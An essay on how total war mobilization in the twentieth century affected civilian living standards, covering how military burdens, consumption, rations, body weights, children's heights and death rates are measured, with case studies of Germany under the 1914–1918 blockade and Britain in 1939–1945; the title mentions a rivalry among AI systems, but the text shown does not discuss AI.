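# Civilian living standards under total war mobilization in the twentieth century, and what they suggest about a rivalry among AI systems

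## Measuring what war takes from civilians

Total war mobilization means turning a large part of an economy's labour, materials and output to war. The European powers did this in the First World War, and the strain broke the economies of Russia, Austria-Hungary and finally Germany. In the Second World War the United States, Britain, the Soviet Union, Germany and Japan each devoted between two fifths and three quarters of national output to the war in their peak years. Governments paid with taxes, loans and newly created money. They also allotted steel, coal, cloth and grain directly to the armed forces and the arms factories, and households shared what remained.

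Civilians lost food, clothing, heating and housing, though not everywhere and not equally. Official American figures show civilian consumption rising during the war. In German-ruled Europe, the occupiers deliberately starved some groups.

Such different wartime experiences can be compared by consumption per head, the goods and services that civilians buy or receive divided by the number of civilians. How much harm a given percentage fall does depends on how far people stood above subsistence, the level of food, warmth and shelter below which they lose health and then die. The economic historian Mark Harrison (1998), in *The economics of World War II*, puts output per head in 1938 at about $6,100 in the United States, $6,000 in Britain and $2,150 in the Soviet Union, all in 1990 prices. A cut of one third would have left the average Soviet citizen far closer to hunger than the average American.

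### The military burden

Figures for wartime consumption are scarce and often poor. Historians usually begin instead with the military burden, which is military spending as a percentage of national output, because the spending figures are better. The table gives the peak burdens that Harrison reports for six powers. Its last column, calculated from his output series, shows the size of each economy in the peak year.

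| Power | Peak burden | Year | Percentage of | Output in that year (1938 = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 42% (current prices), 45% (constant prices) | 1944 | gross national product | 187 |
| Britain | 55% (current prices) | 1943 | net national expenditure | 127 |
| Soviet Union | 61% (constant prices) | 1942 and 1943 | gross national product | 76 in 1942, 85 in 1943 |
| Germany | 70% (both) | 1943 | gross national product | 121 |
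| Japan | 76% (current prices) | 1944 | gross domestic product | 112 |
| Italy | 23% (current prices) | 1941 | gross domestic product | 102 |

The German series stops in 1943. Harrison thinks the burden probably reached three quarters in 1944, before the economy collapsed.

The percentages are not fully comparable because their denominators differ. Gross national product includes the output needed to make up for the year's wear on buildings and machines. A net measure excludes that output, so the same war spending is a larger percentage of it. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) shows how much this can matter. The historian Berenice Carroll had compared a British burden of 64 percent with an American one of 42 percent and concluded that Britain was much more heavily mobilized. Her British figure was a share of net product, excluding sales taxes, and counted repayments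 of prewar defence loans as war spending, while her American figure was a share of gross product, including sales taxes. In the United States, the two denominators differed by more than a fifth of gross product. On a uniform net basis, reported war spending peaked at 57 percent of national income in Britain and 54 percent in the United States.

Foreign aid creates a further problem because two governments can count the same goods. Under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies without immediate payment, the United States counted the goods as federal war spending, while Britain and the Soviet Union counted what they received as part of their own war efforts. Counting only what each country's own economy supplied leaves the American peak at 54 percent and lowers the British peak to 47. Counting whatever each country's forces used, regardless of who supplied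 it, puts Britain ahead, at 57 percent to 47 for the United States.

The home-supplied figure is better for studying living standards, because a tank made in Detroit did not reduce what British households could consume. Using this figure also changes the Soviet record. In the chapter *The Soviet Union*, Harrison (1998) calculates a burden of 61 percent in both 1942 and 1943. After he deducts net imports (goods received from abroad, including aid and plunder, minus goods sent abroad), the burden is 56 percent in 1942 and 51 percent in 1943. The total burden was the same in both years, but the strain on the home economy had begun to ease by 1943.

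Counting workers instead of money does not avoid these difficulties, since someone has to decide who is a war worker. Harrison gives three estimates for the Soviet Union in 1942. Soldiers and workers in munitions-related industries made up 35 percent of the working population. Gosplan, the Soviet planning agency, also counted many of the people who supplied the army and the arms plants with food, fuel, transport and materials, which raises the share to 45 percent. Tracing those supplies back through every stage of production raises it to 52 percent.

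### Why the burden is not the fall in consumption

It is tempting to read a burden of 55 percent as meaning that civilians gave up 55 percent of what they had, or at least that consumption fell by the amount by which the burden rose. Neither follows. A country can use what it produces plus its net imports, and it divides this total between household consumption, the military, investment and civil government. Consumption is therefore what is left over:

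consumption = output + net imports − military spending − investment − civil government

Two invented economies illustrate what war does to civilians. Each produces 100 units in peacetime. During the war, one grows and receives help from abroad, while an enemy invades the other.

| | Growing economy, peace | Growing economy, war | Invaded economy, peace | Invaded economy, war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
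| Output | 100 | 120 | 100 | 66 |
| Net imports | 0 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Available for use | 100 | 130 | 100 | 69 |
| Military | 10 | 66 | 17 | 40.3 |
| Investment | 15 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| Civil government | 10 | 8 | 10 | 4 |
| **Consumption** | **65** | **56** | **55** | **24.7** |
| Military burden | 10% | 55% | 17% | 61% |

In the growing economy, the military takes 66 of 120 units, a burden of 55 percent. Consumption falls 14 percent, from 65 units to 56. Of the 56 units the armed forces gain, only 9 come from households, while 20 come from higher output, 15 from cancelled investment, 10 from abroad and 2 from civil government.

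In the invaded economy the military burden is only six points higher, at 61 percent, yet consumption falls by 55 percent, from 55 to 24.7. The military gains about 23 units while output shrinks by 34, leaving a gap of about 57 units. Cuts to investment cover 18 of these, cuts to civil government 6, and imports 3. The other 30 come from household consumption. Most of the damage comes from the collapse of output, which the military burden does not measure.

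The numbers are invented, but they resemble the British and Soviet positions. By Harrison's 1988 estimates, growth in output covered about two thirds of the wartime increase in domestically supplied war spending in the United States and just over half in Britain. British net imports reached 17 percent of national income in 1940. Soviet output was 34 percent lower in 1942 than in 1940, and net imports in 1942 equaled only 5 percent of that year's output.

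The entry for investment should be treated with some caution, because setting it at zero means letting buildings, machines and stocks wear out or be used up without replacement. This frees resources at once, and Harrison finds that it cushioned Soviet consumption in 1941 and 1942. It cannot go on for long, because locomotives fail, roofs leak and tractors stop for lack of parts. Output then falls, leaving less to divide between the war and civilians. Soviet mobilization in 1942 went far enough to threaten the civilian economy with collapse. A consumption figure for one year of war may therefore include goods and services that people will have to do without later.

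Net imports can also hide losses suffered in another country. In 1942, Germany's net imports, which came from conquered territory, amounted to 17 percent of national income. They lightened the burden on German households and appear in Germany's accounts as a gain. The loss of food and coal shows up only in the living standards of the people Germany took them from.

#### Dividing by the right number of people

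The accounts so far give total consumption, but living standards depend on consumption per head. When a man joins the army, his meals, boots and bed move from the household budget to the military budget, so total household consumption falls even if nobody at home eats less.

Suppose the growing economy has 100 inhabitants and 10 of them go into uniform, roughly the British proportion in 1944. Before the war, 65 units shared among 100 people is 0.65 each. During the war, 56 units shared among 90 civilians is about 0.62 each. The total falls by about 14 percent, but the amount per civilian falls by about 4 percent.

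The historian Richard Overy took the high military share of German income by 1943 as a sign that civilians had lost more than the conventional account allowed. Harrison replied that this does not necessarily follow, because the military budget was feeding, clothing and housing a growing share of German men. Harrison is right that we cannot tell from the military share how much civilians lost, but his objection does not show that they were comfortable.

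Territorial loss has a similar effect. If the invader has also taken a quarter of the invaded economy's 100 inhabitants, the remaining 75 people share 24.7 units and each receives 0.33, compared with 0.55 before the war. Consumption per head has fallen by 40 percent, while total consumption has fallen by 55 percent. The real Soviet figure is of the same order, since household consumption per worker in 1943, its lowest year, was perhaps three fifths of the 1940 level. The per-head figure excludes the people in the lost quarter, who may be faring much worse.

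### Current and constant prices

To calculate a burden, statisticians must add up unlike things, such as tanks, flour and railway journeys, which they can do only by giving each a price. They can use each year's own prices, called current prices, or the prices of one fixed year, called constant prices, which leave only quantities to change. The choice makes an enormous difference for the Soviet Union but little for most other countries. The German burden in 1942 was 64 percent at current prices and 63 percent at constant prices, and the American figures are nearly as close.

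The same fall in civilian output can correspond to very different military burdens, depending on which prices are used. Suppose a country makes 20 units of weapons and 80 of bread, each at a price of 1, so that its military burden is 20 percent. In war it makes 60 units of weapons and 40 of bread, half as much bread as before. At prewar prices the burden is now 60 percent. But long production runs have reduced the price of weapons by a third, and scarcity has doubled the price of bread. At current prices the weapons are worth 40 and the bread 80, so the burden is 40 out of 120, or 33 percent.

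The same thing happened in the Soviet Union, to a greater degree. By 1943 weapon prices were 40 percent below their prewar level, while food prices in the kolkhoz markets, where collective farmers sold their own surplus, had risen about tenfold. Food had therefore become roughly 17 times as expensive relative to weapons. Harrison found in Soviet documents that officials had put 1942 defence spending at 38 percent of national output in current prices and 57 percent in constant prewar prices. They used the Soviet measure of output, which left out most services, so neither figure exactly matches the 61 percent in the table.

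Harrison does not dismiss the lower figure, which reflects how expensive it had become to keep civilians alive. That expense limited how much more the state could divert to the front. But the constant-price figure is the better guide to living standards, because they depend on how much bread people eat, whatever its price in roubles.

Constant prices are not a complete cure. In a preliminary paper, Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, valued the same war effort in three ways, as a share of net product:

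| Prices used | 1942 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of 1937 | 93% | 101% |
| Current prices | 50.5% | 36.5% |
| Current prices, with consumer goods valued by the labour needed to produce them | 74% | 79% |

A country that receives aid can have a share above 100 percent, but this one left civilians almost nothing to live on, and they clearly had more than that. The current-price series was no more believable, since it showed the burden falling steeply in 1943. Harrison rejected both and preferred the compromise in the bottom row, though he admitted that he had only given "numerical expression to the prior opinions with which I started". His 1998 estimate of 61 percent again uses 1937 prices, but with a lower figure for defence spending and gross rather than net output. An estimate of the Soviet burden therefore means little without its price basis, denominator and publication date.

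No constant-price series exists for Japan or Italy, so Japan's 76 percent may overstate or understate the volume of goods that went to the war.

### Consumption figures

A consumption index is the most direct measure of living standards. Statisticians add up what households spent and divide by a price index to remove inflation, or they add up physical supplies of food, cloth and fuel at fixed prices. The index covers the whole range of goods and allows comparison across years, but in wartime it has serious faults involving prices, queues and quality.

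Prices are hard to use as a measure because governments control them. Soviet retail spending rose from 203.5 billion roubles in 1940 to 262.9 billion in 1943, while prices in state and cooperative shops rose by 48 percent. Dividing all spending by that official price rise suggests that the volume of purchases fell by 13 percent. But much of the money was going to the kolkhoz (collective farm) markets. Dividing each market's sales by that market's own prices gives a fall of 64 percent. Both calculations use genuine Soviet data, but only the second measures how much people could buy.

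Controlled prices also produce queues. When a shop sells bread below the price at which supply would meet demand, customers line up to buy it before it runs out. A loaf that cost ten minutes' wages in peacetime may cost the same in war but require a two-hour wait. The index includes the price but not the wait, and it reflects a shopper who queued and went home with nothing only as unspent money.

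Wages and savings are poor substitutes for consumption figures. The Soviet stock of money nearly trebled between 1940 and 1945, and much of it was held by rural households that had sold food at inflated prices. Harrison puts the real public-sector wage in 1945 at roughly half its 1940 value. That figure could understate workers' consumption, because it leaves out the growing share of their food that came through canteens. It could also overstate it, because the calculation assumes that the goods were there to buy.

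Falling quality is the hardest problem to correct for. A coat with less wool or bread with more bran still counts as a coat or as bread in the index. Soviet managers had a particular reason to let quality slip, because their superiors judged them by reported output, and Harrison concludes that official series hid part of the collapse in consumer goods. His remedy is to rely as far as possible on counts of simple physical products, whose quality is harder to disguise. This works for coal and grain but less well for clothing or furniture, where quality matters much more. Disagreement over these corrections, especially those for prices and quality, is also one source of the dispute over whether American consumption rose.

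### Rations and intake

The ration is the food the state promised, while intake is what people ate, including food from the black market, the canteen and the garden. Historians often use rations because governments published them and they are easy to compare, but they can overstate or understate intake.

Soviet ration scales could both overstate and understate what people ate. Rationing covered about half the population, mainly soldiers and public employees, and bread supplied 80 to 90 percent of the calories and protein in the ration. Because the central authorities did not guarantee delivery, workers could receive less than the amount on their cards. Only a privileged minority of essential workers could have lived on the official amounts. The other workers survived by finding more food, so the cards could also understate what they ate. Collective farmers were excluded from the system, so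 the ration scales do not show how they lived.

Most wartime states had a ration hierarchy, which gave groups different amounts of food according to their work, status or race. The average ration therefore doesn't describe what any particular group received. If half the population receives 2,800 kilocalories a day and the other half 1,200, the average of 2,000 looks tolerable even though half the population is starving.

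Estimates of civilians' food intake come from household surveys or harvest figures. In a survey, households weigh and list their food, which captures food from gardens and canteens but tends to miss illegal purchases, since few people will report a crime to a government surveyor. Statisticians can also start from the harvest, add imports, subtract seed, animal feed, waste and the army's share, and divide by the population. This gives only an average, which includes black-market food if it was counted in the harvest but misses grain that farmers hid from the state.

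Even exact figures for how much civilians ate must be compared with how much they needed. War raises the energy people use because they work longer hours, live in colder houses and walk more. Need also varies by job, so a miner will waste away on a diet that keeps a clerk's weight steady.

### Body weight and children's heights

Weighing people avoids most of these problems. Body weight reflects the balance between what people eat and the energy they use, wherever their food comes from, and measuring it doesn't require price data or honest answers. Weight also changes quickly. A kilogram of body fat stores about 7,700 kilocalories, so an adult who eats 300 kilocalories a day less than he uses will lose a little over a kilogram in the first month.

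Weight loss then slows. A lighter body uses less energy, and a hungry person moves less, so weight can settle at a new low level while the shortage continues. Stable weights in the third year of a war therefore do not show that people have enough to eat. Severe hunger can also make the body retain water, so some starving people gain weight as they grow more ill. Factory doctors weigh workers, who may receive the best rations, and army doctors weigh young men, so their records leave out people such as elderly widows on the lowest rations.

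Children's heights reflect deprivation over a longer period. A child who eats too little or is often ill grows more slowly, and investigators can compare the average heights of children of the same age in successive years. A fall in that average from one school year to the next is strong evidence of hardship, and a government cannot raise it by changing official prices.

The measure has weaknesses of its own:

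- It reacts slowly, so it cannot date a crisis to a particular month.
- Children who eat well again after a shortage often catch up, and measurements taken some years later may show little trace of it.
- Disease and heavy work also slow growth, and heights alone cannot separate them from lack of food.
- Parents and governments often feed children first, in which case steady heights may go together with thin and exhausted adults.
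- Schools measure the pupils who still attend. Evacuation, flight and death change that group from year to year.

Steady heights therefore show less than falling heights do. They are consistent with good supply, and also with adults going without.

### Living space

Most of the indicators above concern food, but civilians also lose housing in war, through bombing, invasion and the end of building and repair. The usual measure is floor area per person, which is simple and easy to compare. It also captures a lasting loss. Harrison notes that houses and household goods recovered more slowly after the war than industrial plant, which several countries had expanded while fighting.

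Average floor space per person can stay the same while people's housing gets worse. A town with 1,000 square metres of housing and 100 inhabitants has 10 square metres per person. If ten men leave for the army and bombs destroy a tenth of the housing, 900 square metres remain for 90 people. The average is still 10 square metres, although some families have lost their homes and others have taken in strangers. Floor area also doesn't account for broken windows or unheated rooms, and in a northern winter a family may live in the one room it can warm.

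Changing frontiers also make civilian losses harder to measure. Harrison's 1989 estimates imply that Soviet housing services, which he based on the stock of dwellings, fell by a fifth between 1940 and 1942. Much of the lost housing was in German-occupied territory, as were many of its residents. Crowding in the unoccupied regions depended on how many people had fled or moved east, which a national housing total cannot show.

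### Death rates

Deaths are the gravest loss war causes civilians and, in some respects, the most reliably measured. A death is hard to redefine, and registration offices often kept working after other statistical services had stopped. Historians usually estimate excess deaths, which are deaths above the number expected from peacetime rates. Where excess civilian deaths rise sharply with no fighting nearby, some of the population has probably fallen below subsistence.

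Civilians can lose a third of their consumption, along with their health and most of their comforts, without dying in unusual numbers. Death rates are therefore a measure of extreme deprivation and give little information about less severe losses.

Death rates can also improve while conditions do not. Reported Soviet death rates, apparently excluding deaths from enemy action, rose from 18 per thousand in 1940 to 24 in 1942, then fell to 9 in 1945. Harrison considers these figures incomplete, and he does not accept the fall after 1942 as a sign of recovery, because the most vulnerable people had already died.

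A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 50 people in a population of 1,000 are so frail that 40 percent of them die each year under wartime conditions, while 1 percent of the others die. The death rate is about 30 per thousand in the first year. Because fewer frail people remain, it drops to 22 in the second year and 17 in the third, even though food, heating and medical care have not changed. Falling birth rates also lower the death rate, because they leave fewer infants, who die more often than older children.

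Estimating excess deaths also requires sound population figures and a way to separate causes of death. The usual estimate of 26.6 million Soviet war deaths comes from comparing the population in mid-1941 with the population at the end of 1945. About 2.7 million people emigrated during or after the war, and it is unclear whether the estimate accounts for them. The total includes soldiers, civilians killed by the enemy, and people who died of hunger, cold and disease. Only the last group bears directly on living standards, and the records do not separate it cleanly from the others.

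Regional comparisons help with this because they can leave out areas where there was fighting. In Siberia, far from the front, the death rate also peaked in 1942, at 29 per thousand in the towns and 21 in the countryside. The countryside had more very young and very old people, who ordinarily die at higher rates, so the gap of eight per thousand probably understates how much worse the towns were faring.

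## Germany under blockade, 1914–1918

When the First World War began, Germany was one of the richest industrial countries in Europe and grew most of its own food. By the third winter, many city families were eating turnips meant for cattle. As in Siberia a generation later, the towns fared worse than the countryside, partly because Germany lost imports and partly because of what the war did to its farms and markets.

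### How the food ran short

Estimates of Germany's prewar dependence on imported food range from a tenth to a third. A commission of experts concluded in December 1914 that imports supplied 20 percent of calories and 42 percent of fats. The historian Alan Kramer sees no good reason to doubt those figures in his 1914-1918-online article, *Naval Blockade of Germany*. The commission thought Germany could hold out for years if people changed their diet. The average German ate about 52 kilograms of meat a year, and much of the grain and potato crop went to animals. Because animals turn only a small part of their feed into meat, people could live on a smaller harvest if they ate the crops themselves.

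The Allied blockade tightened slowly. German merchant ships disappeared from the oceans within a week, but the neutral Netherlands and Scandinavian countries went on selling food to Germany, often their own produce, which they replaced with imports from overseas. Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg told a secret meeting of politicians that without these supplies Germany would have been defeated in early 1916. Britain then persuaded the Dutch to limit their exports, and in July 1917 the United States, now in the war, cut off nearly all its trade with them. By 1918 Germany's total imports, adjusted for inflation, had fallen to less than two fifths of their prewar value.

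Germany also lost about 6 million tons of imported animal feed a year, much of it from Russia. It lost Chilean nitrate too, a source of fertilizer and explosives. Chemical firms replaced much of the nitrate by making ammonia from nitrogen in the air. By the end of 1915, industry was supplying 90 percent of the nitrogen needed for explosives and 70 percent of what farms wanted.

The loss of labour was a worse problem for farms. Two thirds of male farm workers joined the army, which also took horses. Women, children, old men and prisoners of war could not do all the remaining work. Over the war the area under wheat and potatoes shrank by nearly a third, and the area under rye, the main bread grain, by almost a quarter. In a release from the Technical University of Munich, TUM (2014), the economist Matthias Blum says that grain production roughly halved between 1914 and 1917. If so, yields per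 hectare also fell, although farmers may have hidden some of the missing grain from officials.

Officials tried to protect consumers by holding down prices. *Food and Nutrition (Germany)* (Davis 2014) describes how they began with wholesale price ceilings on potatoes in late 1914 and bread coupons in January 1915, and two years later had rations and fixed prices for almost every food. But farmers who thought the legal price for potatoes was too low could eat them, feed them to their pigs or sell them privately. In March 1915 the government ordered farmers to slaughter unusually large numbers of livestock and confiscated the potatoes set aside as feed. Farmers and dealers kept withholding food, and goods often disappeared from shops wherever prices were capped. Berlin's black-market price for meat rose from just over one mark before the war to more than 25 marks by September 1918.

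Low prices were only part of the farmers' grievance. *Economics of the World Wars* (Broadberry and Harrison, 2008) explains that peasants sold food mainly to buy manufactured goods, and that factories had turned to supplying the army. Money bought little in the village, so peasants had less reason to sell. British and American farmers, whose governments offered them higher prices, produced more. Regional governments in Germany made matters worse for the big cities. Württemberg, for example, declared that food grown there could not leave.

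In 1916 wet weather and potato blight destroyed roughly half the potato crop, which poorer families relied on when bread was short. People in the cities ate swedes, a coarse turnip, instead during an exceptionally cold winter when coal was also scarce. The crop failure made a shortage unavoidable, but not everyone went short. Kramer cites research that blames farmers in the surplus regions for hoarding potatoes or feeding them to livestock while the cities went hungry.

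### What people ate

At its lowest, in 1916 and 1917, the official ration provided about 1,000 kilocalories a day. TUM says adults had to survive on this amount, which it puts at 50 to 60 percent of their needs, but the figure is more plausible for the ration than for average intake. The history site Roads to the Great War (2019) also says that rations supplied little more than half of required calories, so everyone had to find other food.

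Blum puts average body weight at 60 kilograms in 1914 and 49 in 1917. An adult of 49 kilograms uses well over 1,000 kilocalories a day just lying still, and perhaps 1,500 to 1,800 with housework, queuing and a job, so average intake was probably closer to that range than to the ration. Blum's figures may somewhat overstate the weight loss, because if they cover only civilians, the average would have fallen when heavier young men left for the army, even if nobody at home had grown thinner. Still, a medical officer in Wiesbaden reported in April 1917 that losses of sixty pounds since the start of the war were "no rarity" among healthy adults.

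"We all live off the black market, or else we would starve," a Christian trade unionist in Wuppertal told officials. Davis finds evidence that psychiatric patients and others in institutions who had only official rations did starve.

Farmers and people who could pay black-market prices ate best. Kramer finds that combat troops suffered no serious nutritional deficiency, while about two thirds of civilians were short of food from 1915. People in small towns could often keep a pig or rabbits and grow vegetables, which was much harder in Berlin or the industrial Ruhr. Munitions workers received larger rations and sometimes meals at work. Paul von Hindenburg, who took over the supreme command in 1916, wanted to go further and divide food according to each person's contribution to the war effort, on the principle that those who did not work should not eat.

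Urban women and children of the working and lower middle classes were among the most likely to fall ill, and older people who fell ill were among the most likely to die. Families with little money had almost no room in their budgets to adjust. Before the war, workers in the Rhineland spent an average of 26 marks a month on food, already more than half their income. By the middle of the war they were spending over 60 marks.

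### Children's heights and weights

The best evidence of how the shortage affected people's bodies is a forgotten German compilation of school measurements, which the economic historian Mary Elisabeth Cox found and used in *War, Blockades, and Hunger* (2013). Doctors and trained teachers had weighed and measured pupils aged six to twenty every year from 1914 to 1924, except 1915. The compilation gives averages for 2,426 groups of pupils, based on 590,088 individual measurements from most of the major German states. German schools were divided by class, so Cox could use the type of school to sort children into working, middle and upper classes.

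She then estimated how far children's size in each year differed from 1914, allowing for age, sex, region and class:

| Year | Height compared with 1914 (cm) | Weight compared with 1914 (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| 1916 | 0.00 | +0.11 |
| 1917 | −0.49 | −0.29 |
| 1918 | −1.80 | −0.56 |
| 1919 | −1.74 | −0.57 |
| 1920 | −1.54 | −0.13 |
| 1921 | −1.33 | −0.12 |
| 1922 | −0.43 | +0.02 |
| 1923 | +0.29 | +0.65 |
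| 1924 | +1.37 | +2.90 |

Cox presents these figures as overall changes, but strictly they describe working-class children, because her model estimates a separate trend for each class and uses the working class as the baseline. Their largest loss of height equalled about four months' growth for a ten-year-old, or about a third of the 5.1-centimetre gap between them and upper-class children in 1914.

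At the worst point, between 1917 and 1918, working-class children fell further behind in height for their age while middle- and upper-class children gained slightly. Cox takes this as a sign that the richer children's parents were buying food on the black market. She also finds that, by modern standards, teenage boys were smaller for their age than teenage girls, and suggests that this was because boys needed more food but received an equal share. However, her estimate averages this gap over the whole decade, including 1914, so it cannot show that the war caused the gap.

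The loss of about half a kilogram is small compared with the 11 kilograms that Blum reports for the whole population. Children weigh less than adults, but that explains only part of the difference. Many parents probably went hungry so that their children could eat.

Children recovered quickly once food arrived. The Allies kept up the blockade after the armistice of November 1918 until July 1919, though the first American food reached Germany in March 1919. American Quakers began feeding German children in February 1920. By June they had served 44.6 million meals to children and mothers, each worth roughly 700 kilocalories and added to what the child ate at home. Doctors chose the most malnourished children for the programme, which by 1922 was feeding about a million on its busiest days. Working-class children had regained their 1914 weight by 1922 and their 1914 height by 1923.

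Cox credits the aid for poor children's recovery. Trade had also resumed, and she has no comparable group of poor children who received no meals, so the two effects are hard to separate. But middle- and upper-class children had the same access to reopened trade and recovered more slowly, which supports her explanation. The very large gain in 1924 deserves less weight because the estimate for that year is several times less precise than the others.

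These measurements make it hard to dismiss the hunger as propaganda. They cannot show how much of it the blockade caused.

### How many people died

After the war, the German government claimed that the blockade had killed about 763,000 civilians. According to 1914-1918-online's *War Losses (Germany)*, this figure excluded 150,000 deaths from influenza. The encyclopedia article *Blockade of Germany (1914–1919)* quotes a later estimate, based on a German study of 1928, that attributes 424,000 civilian deaths to the war, not counting about 200,000 from influenza. Kramer puts deaths from diseases related to hunger and malnutrition at between 478,500 and 800,000.

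Published totals differ partly because some include influenza deaths and others do not. But the government's figure of 763,000 and the later one, which is 339,000 lower, both exclude influenza. Timing probably explains part of that gap, because the government's figure was in a newspaper by January 1919, when officials can hardly have had complete death records for 1918. Officials also had a reason to favour a high number, since the blockade was still in force and peace terms were undecided.

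Estimates of deaths from the blockade also depend on the death rate taken as normal and on which deaths are attributed to hunger. Tuberculosis and pneumonia killed people who were underfed but also cold, overworked and crowded together. Attributing every additional civilian death to the blockade blames Britain for all the civilian deaths the war caused.

Deaths among women offer a partial check because they exclude nearly all soldiers. Davis reports just under 468,000 female civilian deaths in 1916, over 523,000 in 1917 and over 644,000 in 1918. Deaths in 1917 and 1918 therefore exceeded the 1916 level by about 231,000 in all, including many from influenza. The true excess was probably larger, because 1916 was already a year of shortage and falling births reduced the number of infant deaths. These figures do not settle the total, but a total in the hundreds of thousands is secure, and 763,000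 is best treated as a claim near the top of the plausible range.

### Blockade or mismanagement?

Cox and the historian C. Paul Vincent both give the most weight to the blockade, and Vincent's *The Politics of Hunger* stresses its deadly effects. Avner Offer, in *The First World War: An Agrarian Interpretation*, argues that Germans ate less and were sometimes hungry but did not starve. Niall Ferguson rejects the idea that hunger defeated Germany. Broadberry and Harrison argue that the country had enough food but too little of it reached the towns. Davis calls the shortages man-made and blames the loss of imports, the army's demands and badly designed controls.

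Kramer accepts the argument about distribution but points out that production did fall. He also separates the effects of the blockade from those of Germany's decision to go to war with its own suppliers. Russia had supplied about a fifth of Germany's imported wheat and nearly half its imported bran, and the war would have ended those sales even without a blockade. In his judgement, the blockade and related economic warfare accounted for at most half of the external causes of the food shortage, and domestic causes probably mattered more than external ones. If both estimates are right, the blockade caused less than a quarter of the shortage.

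That seems too low. If Germany grew 80 of every 100 calories it ate, a fall of a quarter in home production reduced its food supply as much as the loss of all imports. But shortages of feed and fertilizer caused some of the fall in home production, so the blockade's effects fall into both of Kramer's categories.

His other evidence makes a stronger case against the blockade as the main cause. Russia had been a major food exporter, yet its cities were critically short of food by 1916. Germany's calorie supply improved in 1918, when the blockade was nearly complete, although the diet contained less fat and protein. Allied troops who entered western Germany after the armistice found plenty of food in the countryside and shortages in the towns.

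Explanations that weigh the blockade against mismanagement also leave out a third cause, mobilization itself. Germany could not fight a long war on two fronts without taking men and horses from its farms, so even a competent food office would have had a smaller harvest to distribute. Better policy could have spread the loss more evenly, and probably saved many lives, but it could not have restored the prewar diet.

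### The memory of 1918

Hunger helped bring down the monarchy. Davis argues that by 1918 most Germans no longer believed official promises about food, and that this loss of trust contributed powerfully to the unrest behind the November revolution. But Kramer finds that civilian morale played no part in the high command's decision to seek an armistice, which followed defeat on the battlefield.

Many German nationalists nevertheless insisted that the home front had betrayed an undefeated army. The Nazi leadership studied the war closely and expected another blockade. In a 1936 memorandum, Hitler called for independence from imports, and his government promoted home-grown food and synthetic rubber and oil. Since Germany could not produce everything it needed, the regime also planned to dominate a larger European bloc and exploit its resources. Nazi leaders had concluded that Germans might revolt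 if they went hungry and that other countries should feed them. This reasoning led in 1941 to the Hunger Plan for the occupied Soviet Union.

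## Britain, 1939–1945

Britain looked easier to starve than Germany had been in 1914. *Lessons Learned?* (Broadberry and Howlett, 2014) reports that imports met about 70 percent of Britain's food needs before the war, and German submarines were soon sinking the ships carrying this food. Military spending rose from 15 percent of national output in 1939 to 44 percent in 1940, according to University of Warwick figures, and stayed above half from 1941 to 1944. Yet civilian consumption per head fell by only about a sixth, and the average diet lost few calories.

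### Where the resources came from

Britain's output peaked in 1943 at 27 percent above its 1938 level, while household consumption fell from 79 percent of output to 52 percent (Broadberry and Harrison, *The Economics of the Second World War*, 2020).

If Britain's output in 1938 is set at 100 units, households consumed 79 of them, which left 21 for government, investment and exports. In 1943 output was 127 units and households consumed about 66, which left 61. Of the 40 additional units, 27 came from higher output and 13 from lower household consumption. Government spending took about 63 units, two more than remained, so Britain could invest at all only because it received more goods from abroad than it sent.

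Much of the growth in employment came from people who had been out of work. Total employment rose by almost 17 percent between 1938 and 1943, but the working population, which includes the unemployed, grew by only 6 percent. Most of the newcomers were women.

Britain also stopped paying its way abroad. The value of its exports fell by almost half between 1939 and 1943, even though prices were rising, and export firms gave up workers and buildings to war production. Over the whole war the country ran a deficit of about £10 billion with the rest of the world. Broadberry and Howlett show how it covered this:

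- about £5.4 billion of net government borrowing, mainly from the United States
- about £3.4 billion of other liabilities
- about £1.1 billion from selling foreign investments

Many of the liabilities were payments in sterling that suppliers such as Argentina could not spend until the war ended, so these countries were in effect lending to Britain. The American share was largely Lend-Lease, most of which Britain never had to repay. The historian David Edgerton, writing in Broadberry and Harrison, estimates that Lend-Lease added more than 15 percent to what the British economy produced in 1944. Harrison puts net imports at only 9 percent of national income that year, probably because his figure deducts the goods and services Britain supplied to others.

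Edgerton argues that dependence on imports was a strength. Because other countries grew much of its food, Britain needed relatively few farm workers and could put more people into factories and the armed forces. The argument is persuasive, but the advantage lasted only as long as the ships got through.

Britain also freed resources for the war by cutting investment in buildings and machines. In *The Civilian Economy*, a chapter of the official history *British War Economy* (1949), Keith Hancock and Margaret Gowing describe civilian equipment wearing out at an uncomfortably high rate from 1942 to 1944. They conclude that some of the cuts went too deep because the war lasted six years. An estimate summarized in Danny Reviews puts net wartime losses at around 20 percent of prewar wealth. This figure appears to include war deaths, valued at the cost of raising and educating a worker, so it probably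 measures more than worn-out capital.

### How far consumption fell

The best single estimate of the fall in consumption per head is 16 percent, from *The Impact of the War on Civilian Consumption*, a 1945 report by British, American and Canadian officials. They compared purchases in 1938 and 1944, using prewar prices as far as they could. The rough account above also implies a fall of 16 percent, but the match is partly luck, because that account covers total consumption in 1943, while the officials measured consumption per civilian in 1944.

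*War of attrition* (Harrison and Voth 2025) reproduces a less favorable series, which shows real civilian spending on consumer goods falling by 24 percent between 1939 and 1943. If that series leaves out services such as rent and bus fares, which held up well, the omission would explain much of the difference.

Nearly all of the fall had happened by 1941. Total purchases were only slightly below the 1941 level in 1942 and 1943, and slightly above it in 1944. But some goods almost disappeared, while people bought more of others. The table shows the officials' estimates for the main groups.

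| Percentage change in purchases per head | Britain, 1938–44 | United States, 1939–44 | Canada, 1939–44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | −11 | +8 | +13 |
| Alcohol and tobacco | +8 | +33 | +24 |
| Clothing and footwear | −34 | +23 | +22 |
| Housing (rent, local taxes and water) | +9 | +14 | not separate |
| Fuel and power | −2 | +32 | +28 |
| Household goods, mainly electrical and metal | −82 | −23 | −13 |
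| Other household goods | −51 | +26 | +15 |
| Motoring | −95 | −52 | −52 |
| Public transport | +13 | +87 | +95 |
| Amusements | +10 | +10 | +53 |
| **All goods and services** | **−16** | **+16** | **+16** |

The figures for household goods, public transport and amusements stop at 1943, and the British figure for electrical and metal goods starts from 1935.

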